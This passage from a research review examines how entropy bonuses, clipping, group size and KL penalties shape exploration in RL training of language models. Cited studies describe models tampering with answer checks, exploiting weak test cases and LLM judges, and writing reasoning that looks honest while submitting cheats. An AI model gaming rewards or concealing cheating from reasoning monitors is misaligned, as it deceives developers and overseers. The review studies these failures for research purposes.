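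Temperature can have the opposite effect once a model has learned an exploit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) varied the temperature only at test time, for models that had learned to tamper with the check on their answers. A model that had seen examples of tampering before reinforcement learning tampered in 96.3% of its answers when it always chose the most likely token, and in 85.0% at a temperature of 1. A model that had learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone showed little difference. So a low temperature may reduce the number of loopholes a model finds during training but make it use a known one more consistently afterwards.

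### An entropy reward for a model that writes summaries

The other sweep treated entropy as reward. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts. The proxy reward came from a reward model, a network that predicts which summary people would prefer. Another language model compared each summary with one written by a person, as a stand-in for the true reward. The trained models could exploit the reward model by writing summaries that it scored too highly.

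A summary y of a post x earned

r(x, y) − (α/|y|) ln π(y|x)

where r is the reward model's score and |y| is the number of tokens. The second term is the average surprise per token: a summary whose tokens each had a probability of 50% earns 0.69α. Without the division by length, a model could collect more entropy reward by writing more, much like the agents in the chain task that avoided finishing.

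Çağatan and Akgün tried six values of α. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three models soon over-optimised at every value, optimising the reward model's score at the expense of real quality. At a tenth of that learning rate, the smallest model trained stably and wrote better summaries than before, but it did about as well with α = 0. The middle model over-optimised at every α even at a twentieth of the original rate, but it remained stable at the original rate with a KL penalty and no entropy reward. In these runs, the learning rate and the KL penalty mattered far more than the size of the bonus.

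The KL penalty and the entropy bonus respond differently when a model drifts into strange text. If the original model gives a token a probability of 0.1% and training raises it to 50%, the KL penalty subtracts ln 500, or about 6.2, times β from the reward whenever the model picks that token. The penalty grows if the probability rises further. The entropy bonus does not depend on the original model. It rewards any unlikely token, even if the summary makes no sense, so it does not pull the model back towards its original behaviour.

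In the stable runs entropy fell during training, and in the over-optimised runs it rose. Çağatan and Akgün describe this as a correlation. Rising entropy could cause over-optimisation or result from it, since a model that has drifted into odd text may spread probability over more possible next words. To test this, they reversed the sign of the entropy term so that it rewarded predictable summaries. The smallest model then no longer over-optimised at the high learning rate. But no coefficient gave a stable improvement for the middle model, so penalising entropy isn't a dependable remedy.

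Each combination of settings had one seed. The comparison with the KL penalty also replaces one term with another, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding an entropy bonus to training that already has a KL penalty. Adding the bonus is more common in practice, and the KL penalty would then still pull the model back towards the reference model.

### Clipping, group size and the KL penalty

Other settings can also determine whether a model learns a rare exploit. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tests also misbehaved in unrelated situations. The replication used open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and programming problems whose automatic tests had three known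 weaknesses.

The models learned about the weaknesses in one of two ways. In some runs, the prompt described them and included a request not to use them. In others, the model first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents that described them, and the prompt didn't mention them. After training on the documents but before reinforcement learning, these models cheated only very rarely unless the prompt encouraged it.

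Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration to get these models to learn the exploits, so they raised the upper clipping limit and the number of rollouts per prompt. With both changes, the two Olmo models learned to cheat on both seeds, but the two GPT-OSS models still didn't.

The clipping limit, also used in PPO, caps how much the policy can change. If the upper limit is 20% and each batch uses all of it, a token takes 22 batches to go from a probability of 1% to 50%. With the 28% limit that Liu and colleagues used, it takes 16. A higher upper limit thus mainly helps rare behaviour that has just been rewarded, whereas an entropy bonus raises the probability of rare tokens whether or not they were rewarded.

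Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare exploit. If an exploit occurs in 1% of rollouts, 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one, compared with 47% of groups of 64. If only one rollout in a group succeeds, its advantage is 7.9 in a group of 64, about twice as large as in a group of 16. For very rare exploits, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per group about doubles the average push towards the exploit.

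Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) provide better evidence on group size in *SimHack*. They trained small models on coding problems in 325 runs, with 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the rollouts used a loophole. Runs with larger groups reached that point sooner. Golechha and colleagues, by contrast, changed group size and clipping together and report no matched runs with the old values, so we can't tell from their account how much either change contributed.

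They did vary the KL penalty by itself. When the prompt described the weaknesses, all four models learned to cheat at most of the values tried, from β = 0 to 0.02. In a further sweep up to β = 0.1, the larger Olmo model learned to cheat faster at lower values. This would be expected if the reference model rarely cheats, because the penalty then holds back the exploit in particular. Liu and colleagues saw no such trend in recall, but recall measures how many loopholes a model finds within ten rounds, not how quickly it adopts one.

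The penalty also appeared to make the models' written reasoning misleading more often. Golechha and colleagues compared two runs of the smaller Olmo model that differed only in β. Both cheated at similar rates, but at β = 0.02 the model much more often wrote as though it were solving the problem properly and then submitted a cheat. They saw the same pattern in the larger model but consider it preliminary because they had few seeds. If it holds, researchers who detect exploits by reading a model's reasoning will undercount them under a KL penalty. A comparison of entropy bonuses should therefore check the submitted answers.

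### Predicting which exploit wins

These settings matter because training can only reinforce what a model tries. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) turned this idea into a prediction they could record before training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. These judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single symbol or a bare claim to be correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of this kind.

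They calculated an exposure score for each pattern:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the model's responses that follow a given pattern before reinforcement learning, measured from 16 samples on each of 250 problems. The false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer, measured by submitting it to the judge on 471 problems. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of responses and fools the judge 30% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1 rewarded exploits per step.

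The unmodified model followed one of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the worthless patterns. They made three versions, in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0% of the examples, respectively. Comparing the versions shows whether a higher propensity to produce the patterns makes exploitation more likely even when the judge stays the same.

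The 24 core runs combined four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three versions of the model. Another nine runs used three judges held back to test whether the prediction would carry over to them, and three control runs used a model without the added patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test answers that used it, were wrong and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests.

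Exploitation became established in seven of the core runs, five of the held-out runs and none of the controls. The table compares three ways of predicting it. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | First exploit correctly predicted | Separates exploited from unexploited patterns in core runs |
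|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |

A pattern with twice the exposure also took hold in about half as many steps. Each exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time it took hold. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs.

Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten more runs. In four of these, they blocked one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted the next winner in three. In the other six, the fine-tuning examples contained only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the other scores predicted different winners. Exposure was correct in all six. All nine correctly predicted winners took hold within the predicted range of steps.

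However, seven of the 12 core pairings showed exploitation when the problems were hard, and none did when they were easy. Early in training, judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems, so an accepted exploit stood out from its group and received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. Judges accepted about two thirds of answers to easy problems, and an accepted exploit there received an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8.

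No run included an entropy bonus, but the exposure score can be used to estimate the effect of one. If a bonus made every exploit five times as common in the untouched model, total exposure would rise from at most 0.03 to about 0.14, still only about one-fourteenth of the lowest level at which any pattern took hold. The same bonus could matter a great deal for a pattern with an exposure of 0.5. This is the earlier discovery calculation with measured rates instead of assumed ones.

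A bonus could also change which exploit comes to dominate. Suppose one pattern has a propensity of 4% and fools the judge 30% of the time, while another has a propensity of 1% and fools it 90% of the time. Their exposures are 3.1 and 2.3, so the first should dominate. If a bonus flattens the policy as much as a temperature of 1.5 would, the first pattern becomes only 2.5 times as common as the second, instead of four times. The second then has the higher exposure, so the model would come to favour the more reliable exploit.

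Something similar happened later in training. In four two-pattern runs, the judge accepted the dominant exploit less often than the other. In three of these, the other exploit became dominant before step 300. In the fourth, the model had stopped producing the other exploit, so the first one stayed. An entropy bonus would make such disappearances rarer. It might also keep the model making honest attempts, but these would have difficulty replacing an exploit that the judge accepts 61% of the time, because the model solves only about 17% of the hard problems and so gets less reward for honest attempts.

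Work on coding models also suggests that propensity matters. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit faulty tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers tried many different training settings without much success. They then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When not asked to cheat, the smaller GPT-OSS model exploited about 25% of the new cases, while the larger Qwen model stayed below 5%.

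Propensity alone doesn't reliably predict how soon a model will start cheating often when the rest of the training changes. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial exploit rate could take much longer to reach the point where half of its rollouts cheated. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts all affected when that happened, as did chance. Lyu and colleagues kept those settings fixed, which probably helps explain why exposure was such a good predictor in their study. Exposure predicts which exploit will become dominant under one training recipe, whereas a study of entropy bonuses would compare different recipes.

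### Does low entropy at the start speed up exploitation?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make a more direct argument for variety in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They propose that cautious early training leaves a model with low entropy, and that such a model then exploits a faulty reward faster. If they are right, an entropy bonus before or during the early stage might prevent some later exploits.

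The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The method's parameter β, which controls how closely the model stays to a reference model, was set to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning, using the average score of three reward models as the proxy reward. The true reward was accuracy on school mathematics problems. They measured damage by summing the gap between proxy and true reward over all steps where the gap was positive. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively, so the version kept closest to the reference model did worst.

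The argument that entropy caused this has a problem in its mathematics. Sahoo and colleagues state as a proposition that entropy never rises as β rises. Their proof starts from the best policy for a given β, in which the probability of an answer y is proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

A larger β makes the exponential factor more even across answers, so the proof sketch ends with the conclusion that entropy doesn't fall as β rises. The longer proof in the appendix reaches the same conclusion. This is the opposite of the proposition, although both proofs are presented as confirming it.

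Entropy can move in either direction as β increases. The longer proof leaves out a term for the reference model, and that term disappears only if the reference is uniform. In one example, the reference is the 97/1/1/1 policy, one of the three rare actions has a reward of 1, and all other actions have a reward of 0. At β = 0.05, the best policy almost always takes the rewarded action, so its entropy is close to zero. At β = 0.2, it mainly splits its choices between the rewarded action and the reference's most likely action, and its entropy is 0.72 nats. At β = 1, it is nearly back to the reference, and its entropy is 0.23 nats. Staying close to the reference therefore lowers entropy if the reference is already narrow, but it can raise entropy compared with a model that has narrowed onto a single high-scoring answer.

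The measurements provide little support for the argument. All three versions started reinforcement learning with an entropy of about 0.81 to 0.82, yet the damage differed almost fivefold. Sahoo and colleagues also expected the cautious version to lose the most entropy during reinforcement learning, but its entropy rose slightly, while that of the least cautious version fell slightly.

Their damage figures are also hard to interpret. They divide each reward by its initial value plus a tiny constant, which prevents division by zero, and then subtract. The gap was negative for most of the training, and for the least cautious version it reached −3 million. A first batch with no correct answers could explain this number, because dividing a later accuracy of 36% by the tiny constant gives about 3 million. Since the damage measure ignores negative gaps, the least cautious version could look safe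 partly because of its score on the first batch.

With only three versions and apparently one run of each, the damage would rise in step with β one time in six by chance, even if β had no effect. Sahoo and colleagues also made the KL penalty during reinforcement learning proportional to β, so the versions differed in both the early training and the reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore compares overall levels of caution and can't isolate the effect of starting entropy.

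An entropy bonus would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could train several versions with the same β and different values of α until their entropies differed by much more than 0.01, then give them all the same reinforcement learning with the bonus switched off. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) found that the base model, dataset and sampling temperature all substantially change a model's entropy at the start of training, so the right α would depend on the model and the task. The experimenter would do better to aim for set levels of entropy than to copy a coefficient from another study.

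## What the bonus does to policy diversity and reward

Researchers have measured entropy's effect on policy diversity and task reward far more often than its effect on unintended behaviour. Most of the experiments on diversity and reward contain no known loophole, and nobody counted exploits or accidents in them. They are still relevant because an agent can only replace an exploit with the intended behaviour if it tries the intended behaviour. A bonus that makes a policy less predictable without leading it to new behaviour is unlikely to cause that change.

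### Cloned agents on four Atari games

A 2025 student project for a Stanford course took cloned agents, which learn by imitating recorded play, for four Atari games and fine-tuned them with reinforcement learning for one million steps. It set the bonus coefficient α to 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9. The bonus spread the agents' probability more evenly over the moves they already used, but the agents found no new strategies. At high values of α, they lost the skill they had started with.

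The bonus also moved the policies away from their starting point, and the exponential formula suggests why. Suppose a clone takes its favourite of four moves 97% of the time. In many frames of a game, the choice hardly matters. If the favourite is worth only 0.05 more than the other moves, the best policy takes it 48% of the time at α = 0.05 and 27% of the time at α = 0.5, which is close to random. Keeping the clone's habits in such frames earns almost no extra reward, so the bonus moves the policy away from them.

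A small bonus does little damage where the choice of move matters, but a larger one does more. If the best move is worth 1 more than the others, its probability stays near 100% at α = 0.05, but drops to 71% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0.9. A manoeuvre that needs ten such moves in a row would then succeed about 3% of the time at α = 0.5 and 0.1% of the time at α = 0.9. The same problem can affect tasks that need precise actions and text from language models, which became incoherent at α = 0.1.

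If the clone had learned an exploit, this kind of noise would have interrupted it without teaching the agent another way to play. But this was a student project on four games, and one million steps is a short run for Atari, so the cloned agents might have found something new with more time. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) compared algorithms after ten million steps. They blame early entropy collapse for agents dropping exploratory behaviour too soon, and their modified PPO had the highest score in 22 of 49 games.

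### Why entropy falls when likely answers earn the reward

Most of the recent work on entropy concerns language models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and the result determines the reward.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which updates lower entropy. If updates are small and each action has its own independent score, the change in entropy is proportional to

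− average of π(a) × A(a) × (ln π(a) + H)

The average is over actions sampled from the policy, A(a) is the advantage, and H is the current entropy. The bracketed term is positive for likely actions and negative for unlikely ones. Rewarding a likely action therefore lowers entropy and penalising it raises entropy, while both effects reverse for unlikely actions.

A model that gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time has an entropy of 0.61 nats. If the more likely answer is correct, entropy falls from the first update and reaches 0.33 nats when that answer has a probability of 90%. If the other answer is correct, entropy first rises to 0.69 nats, where the two are equally likely, and then falls as the correct answer becomes more likely. A pretrained model often starts in the first case, because it already tends to favour correct answers.

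In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar account by training one model only on its successes and another only on its failures. The first quickly lost entropy, while the second's entropy stayed high. Training on successes mostly reinforces what the model was already likely to write, and training on failures mostly weakens it.

Entropy can fall very fast. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on mathematics problems with GRPO. The model's entropy fell from about 0.25 nats per token to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. Petrenko and colleagues found that GRPO removed nearly 90% of the entropy of larger Qwen 3 models.

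These effects do not depend on whether the rewarded answer is honest. If a checker accepts an exploit that the model already uses often, training lowers entropy around the exploit. If the exploit is rare at first, entropy rises as the model uses it more often, then falls once it becomes the usual answer. Rising entropy during training therefore does not prove that the model is exploring in a healthy way.

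### When more entropy raised accuracy, and when less did

Two of these studies added a fixed entropy bonus to GRPO and measured average accuracy on the same six mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the result of each study's own adaptive method.

| Study and model | GRPO | GRPO with a fixed bonus | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.5% | 47.8% | 52.4% |
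| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.8% | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2% | 44.5% | 48.6% |
| Hao and colleagues, the same with almost no clipping | 44.9% | 46.0% | 48.5% |

The bonus helped every time, but with the same model and training problems the gain was 2.3 points in one study and 0.3 in the other. Part of the difference may come from how Xu and colleagues chose the model to evaluate. They saved a copy every ten steps and kept the one with the highest average on the test benchmarks themselves, which hides damage that occurs later in the run. With their bonus of α = 0.01, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps and the answers became much longer.

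In Xu and colleagues' experiments, making fewer, larger updates did more for accuracy than the bonus. Their ordinary GRPO made eight updates from each batch of answers, so the later updates used answers from a slightly outdated policy. When they made one larger update per batch, with a higher learning rate, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 50.1%, although entropy still fell to nearly zero. These two runs earned the highest training reward of the methods they tracked. A model with almost no entropy can therefore be very good at earning its reward, which is a problem if the reward is faulty.

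Preserving entropy seems to matter more when the model has to discover something. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen 3 models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by operating simulated apps. Models that kept more entropy over the whole of training did better on the test, and the link was stronger on AppWorld. The researchers suspect that the Qwen 3 models had already trained heavily on similar mathematics problems and had little left to discover there. If two runs had similar entropy until the very end of training, a difference in their final entropy mattered little.

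However, these are correlations across different algorithms. The best AppWorld scores, 79% on the normal test and 71% on the harder one, came from a method with no explicit entropy control. It made one update per batch and lost less entropy than GRPO on its own.

In another experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one of the two tasks and then on the other, with three seeds. Models that had lost their entropy under GRPO did poorly on the second task, while models that had kept it continued to learn. If the same holds when only the reward changes, a model that has lost its entropy would be slow to unlearn an exploit after developers repair a faulty reward late in training.

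Lowering entropy can also raise accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Agarwal and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, who trained models directly to lower their entropy and reported substantial gains even without checking any answers during training. To see how, suppose a model answers one problem correctly 60% of the time and another 10% of the time, and otherwise gives the same wrong answer each time. If training makes it always give its most likely answer, average accuracy rises from 35% to 50%, but its chance of solving the second problem at least once in 32 attempts falls from 97% to zero.

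Exploits would follow the same pattern. If training only sharpened a model's existing preferences, a model that exploits in 40% of its attempts would stop exploiting, and one that exploits in 60% would come to exploit in every attempt.

Chen and colleagues don't think that low entropy alone is enough to improve accuracy. They trained Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on rewards decided by a coin flip. Entropy fell, and accuracy on a standard set of maths problems could improve in all three families. But they found that neither the fall in entropy nor the clipping that caused it explained the gains. The conflict between studies that raise entropy and studies that lower it is easier to understand if entropy is mostly a by-product of which answers a model learns to prefer.

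### How clipping changes entropy without a bonus

Clipping in PPO and GRPO has a lower and an upper limit. With both set at 20%, the update stops pushing a rewarded token up once its probability reaches 1.2 times the old value, and stops pushing a penalised token down once its probability falls to 0.8 times the old value. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two limits have opposite effects on entropy.

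A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% never reaches it, because its limit would be 108%. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by restricting how far the probability of a rare token can rise after it earns a reward. The lower limit raises entropy by protecting rare tokens, because the push on a penalised 1% token stops at 0.8%.

The argument requires one token to dominate at most positions in the text, as is usual in language models. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most likely token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues started from a network with random weights, whose token probabilities are almost uniform, clipping had no consistent effect on entropy.

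Another experiment used random rewards to separate the effect of clipping on entropy from the effect of learning. A random reward favours no answer, so without clipping, entropy should stay roughly constant on average. With both clipping limits at 20%, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models because the upper limit had the larger effect.

With real rewards, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics in three ways, with three runs of each. The table gives averages over four benchmarks. Pass@32 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 32 attempts.

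| Clipping | Accuracy per attempt | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 20% | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Removing the upper limit let the model solve more problems at least once, but hardly raised its chance of success on a single attempt. Park and colleagues then tried 15 combinations of limits on a smaller model and an easier benchmark. Settings with more entropy had a higher pass@32, but entropy was not clearly related to accuracy per attempt.

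A higher upper limit helps models learn a rare exploit in the same way if the checker accepts the exploit. Golechha and colleagues raised the limit for this reason when they wanted models to learn coding exploits.

The number format can also affect entropy. Many training programs round log probabilities to 16 bits before computing the ratio used for clipping. Petrenko and colleagues prove that a common rounding format makes this ratio slightly too high on average, so it reaches the upper clipping limit more often and the lower one less often. They corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format while training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with an upper limit of 28% and a lower limit of 20%. On AppWorld, entropy had collapsed before the two changes and rose rapidly after them.

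Two laboratories could therefore use the same α and see entropy move in opposite directions. Anyone who compares exploit rates at different values of α has to keep the clipping limits and number format fixed, and should report each run's measured entropy.

### What newer methods do in place of a fixed coefficient

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization* that a fixed coefficient works unreliably across models and tasks, and that tasks of different difficulty need different amounts of exploration. They therefore adapt α during training, both in this paper and in its later version, *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*. Soft actor-critic did the same for robots in 2018. In *Entropy Scheduling in Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2026) instead change the level of entropy during training, and report consistent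 gains across several models and algorithms.

Petrenko and colleagues also object to the ordinary bonus on practical grounds, because calculating it exactly requires the model's score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For an answer of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, those scores take up about 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes each. Their method, REPO, needs only the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote. It raises the advantage of unlikely tokens and lowers that of likely ones. One version is mathematically the same as an entropy bonus estimated from samples.

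A simple controller sets the strength of this adjustment. It records the entropy in the first round of training, then doubles the adjustment when entropy is below that level and halves it when entropy is above it. If entropy stays too high, the adjustment changes sign and lowers entropy. A second method, ADAPO, moves the upper clipping limit between 20% and 32% for the same purpose. Both methods kept entropy steady and scored higher than the methods they were built on.

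Xu and colleagues rebalance the updates themselves. They estimate how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy, and calculate

λ = (total decrease − total increase) / (total decrease + total increase)

One method multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ. If the decreases add up to 3 and the increases to 1, a λ of 0.5 brings both totals to 1.5.

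This method had the highest average accuracy in their comparison, but it is unclear how much the balancing contributed. The average value of λ during training was only 0.001, which changes an update by 0.1%. The ablation also has a faulty baseline, because its row for GRPO with one update per batch repeats the scores of ordinary GRPO (45.5% on average) instead of the 50.1% in the main results. Compared with 50.1%, a fixed λ of 0.001 brought no gain, and balancing only one side added less than one percentage point.

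Hao and colleagues weaken updates that would change entropy a lot in either direction. The token with the largest expected change keeps 70% of its update, and tokens with almost no expected change keep all of it. In their runs with almost no clipping, entropy rose rapidly with a fixed bonus, but with this method it fell at first and then stayed steady.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, link high entropy to exploratory steps in a model's reasoning. Their method adds an entropy-based term to the advantage, so uncertain tokens get more credit. Hao and colleagues found that this can speed up collapse, because updates at uncertain tokens change entropy the most and the extra credit amplifies that change, whether entropy is rising or falling. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, found that the same method ended with the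 highest entropy of those they tracked. Their training recipe was modelled on DAPO, whose higher upper clipping limit favours rising entropy, so the two results are compatible.

Yeo and colleagues' own method, EAPO, gives uncertain tokens more of the credit when an answer is right and confident tokens more of the blame when it is wrong. They based this on an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model and 20 mathematics problems. They cut off the model's answers at points of high or low entropy and had it write 64 new continuations from each point.

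| Original answer | Success after restarting at a confident point | Success after restarting at an uncertain point |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Wrong | 7.0% | 16.3% |

A wrong answer was more than twice as likely to be corrected from an uncertain point. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the same model averaged 24.5% with equal credit for all tokens, 31.0% with EAPO, and 22.6% with both of EAPO's preferences reversed.

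EAPO could discourage some exploits and reinforce others. If the checker rejects an exploit that the model uses confidently, the method concentrates the penalty on the confident steps and does not penalize the alternatives. If the checker accepts a rare exploit, the uncertain tokens that led to it can get up to four times as much credit as the confident ones. These experiments rewarded correct mathematical answers, so they don't show how much faster an exploit would spread.

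### Different words, different solutions and different strategies

Researchers measure diversity in language models at three levels. Token entropy measures variety in word choice. Comparing many complete answers to the same problem measures variety between whole solutions. Counting the different approaches among those answers, such as solving a geometry problem with coordinates or with similar triangles, measures variety between strategies.

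As in the text gridworlds, an ordinary entropy bonus on tokens mostly rewards variety in wording rather than in strategy. Suppose an answer contains ten places where two synonyms fit equally well, and one place where the model chooses between two strategies. Choosing evenly between the synonyms adds 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 nats, of entropy, while choosing evenly between the strategies adds 0.69. The equivalent in a game is varying single moves, as the cloned Atari agents did, rather than following a different plan.

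| Study | Between words | Between whole solutions | Between strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrenko and colleagues | Entropy per token | Accuracy only | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Entropy per token | Pass@8 to pass@64 | No |
| Park and colleagues | Entropy per token | Pass@32 | No |
| Hao and colleagues | Entropy per token | Pass@256 to pass@1,024 | No |
| Yeo and colleagues | Entropy per token | Pass@k and repeated final answers | Yes |

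Pass@k measures variety between solutions only indirectly, because it rises both when a model tries more approaches and when it gets better at the one approach it has.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote more varied text with the fixed bonus but solved fewer different problems. On a competition set of 30 problems, the bonus raised accuracy per attempt from 26.7% to 31.7%, but pass@32 fell from 59.8% to 50.1%, a loss of about three problems. These results need some caution because, with the bonus, pass@16 on this set was lower than pass@8, which can't happen if both come from the same attempts. But pass@32 also fell on the other three sets they tested, and GRPO with one update per batch, whose entropy had collapsed, had a higher pass@32 than ordinary GRPO.

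This looks inconsistent with Park and colleagues' finding that entropy and pass@32 rise together. The source of the entropy may explain the difference, because a uniform bonus, unlike a higher clipping limit, also raises the probability of rare tokens that have never earned a reward.

Yeo and colleagues measured all three levels. For final answers, they took problems that the untrained 4-billion-parameter model mostly got wrong and calculated how often two answers to the same problem agreed. Adding the entropy term to the advantage hardly made the answers more varied, with agreement at 15.9% compared with 16.6% after GRPO. With EAPO, agreement was 10.1%.

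To compare strategies, Yeo and colleagues used one language model to summarise the approach in each answer and another to group the summaries. The second model was not told which method had produced each answer or whether it was correct. They then pooled all the successful strategies for each problem and calculated the share each method found. In 32 attempts, EAPO found 62.2%, compared with about 51.6% for GRPO. In a related model, however, EAPO ended with lower entropy than the method with the entropy term, so finding more strategies did not require the most varied wording.

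This last measure comes closest to what an experiment on exploits would need. But it counts only strategies that reach a correct answer, and it relies on a language model to decide which strategies are distinct. With a faulty checker, researchers would have to sort the accepted strategies into legitimate ones and exploits. They would also have to record how often the model uses each, because a bonus could increase the number of strategies while the model still used an exploit in nearly every attempt.

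## How much results vary between environments and seeds

Two training runs with the same code, reward and entropy coefficient α can produce agents that behave differently, because the seed sets the network's initial parameters and every random choice during training. If exploits are rarer in runs with an entropy bonus, the experimenter has to check how often a difference of that size would appear between runs that differ only in their seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, with the same settings but different seeds. When the researchers split these runs into two groups of five, the difference between the groups was statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016).

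### One hundred agents with the same training

The best measurements of how much an unintended behaviour varies between environments and seeds come from agents that learn the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If the designer wanted it to look for lines, the agent had learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

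Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether retraining would produce the same preference. They shrank the mazes to five by five cells, which shortened a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their seeds. Each agent then played the same 1,000 new levels. A trained agent typically reached an object in 4 steps, while an agent acting at random took 96, so the researchers could tell an unusual goal from poor navigation. Agents stepped on an object they weren't looking for about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of levels counted as a full preference.

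| Training goal and background | Choice in the test | How the 100 agents divided |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, textured | Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem, several had no preference |
| Yellow line, textured | Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
| Yellow line, black | Red line or green line | Roughly even, many with no strong preference |
| Red line, black | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even |

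The agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue layers. Yellow appears in both the red and green layers, so an agent can find a yellow line through either one, and its choice makes no difference until the test. On black backgrounds, an agent's preference between the green and the red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. The apparent preference for colour or shape was therefore partly an arbitrary choice of layer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain the even split in the last row.

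In a larger follow-up, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If the true rate is 1 in 512, an experiment with 100 runs would find no such agent 82% of the time. But the true rate is very uncertain, with an exact 95% interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers searched for unusual behaviour of any kind, so they were likely to find some.

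None of these experiments varied α. Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from the code and settings of Langosco and colleagues, who used α = 0.01. An agent that finds the line through the red layer can take the same actions, with the same probabilities, as one that uses the green layer, and both then earn the same entropy bonus. The bonus therefore does not directly favour either goal, although it could affect which layer the network learns to use first. An experiment that varied α would have to distinguish the bonus's effect from variation between seeds, because the seed alone can determine which goal the agent learns.

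Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents on different goals or sequences of goals, with one seed for each. Shape usually guided their agents more strongly than colour. Patterns across so many agents are informative, but a difference between two agents could come from their seeds.

### How many runs a comparison needs

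Suppose each run either ends in an exploit or doesn't, with probability p₁ without a bonus and p₂ with one. Experimenters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The approximate number of runs per setting is then

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂.

| Share of runs that exploit | Runs needed per setting |
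|---|---|
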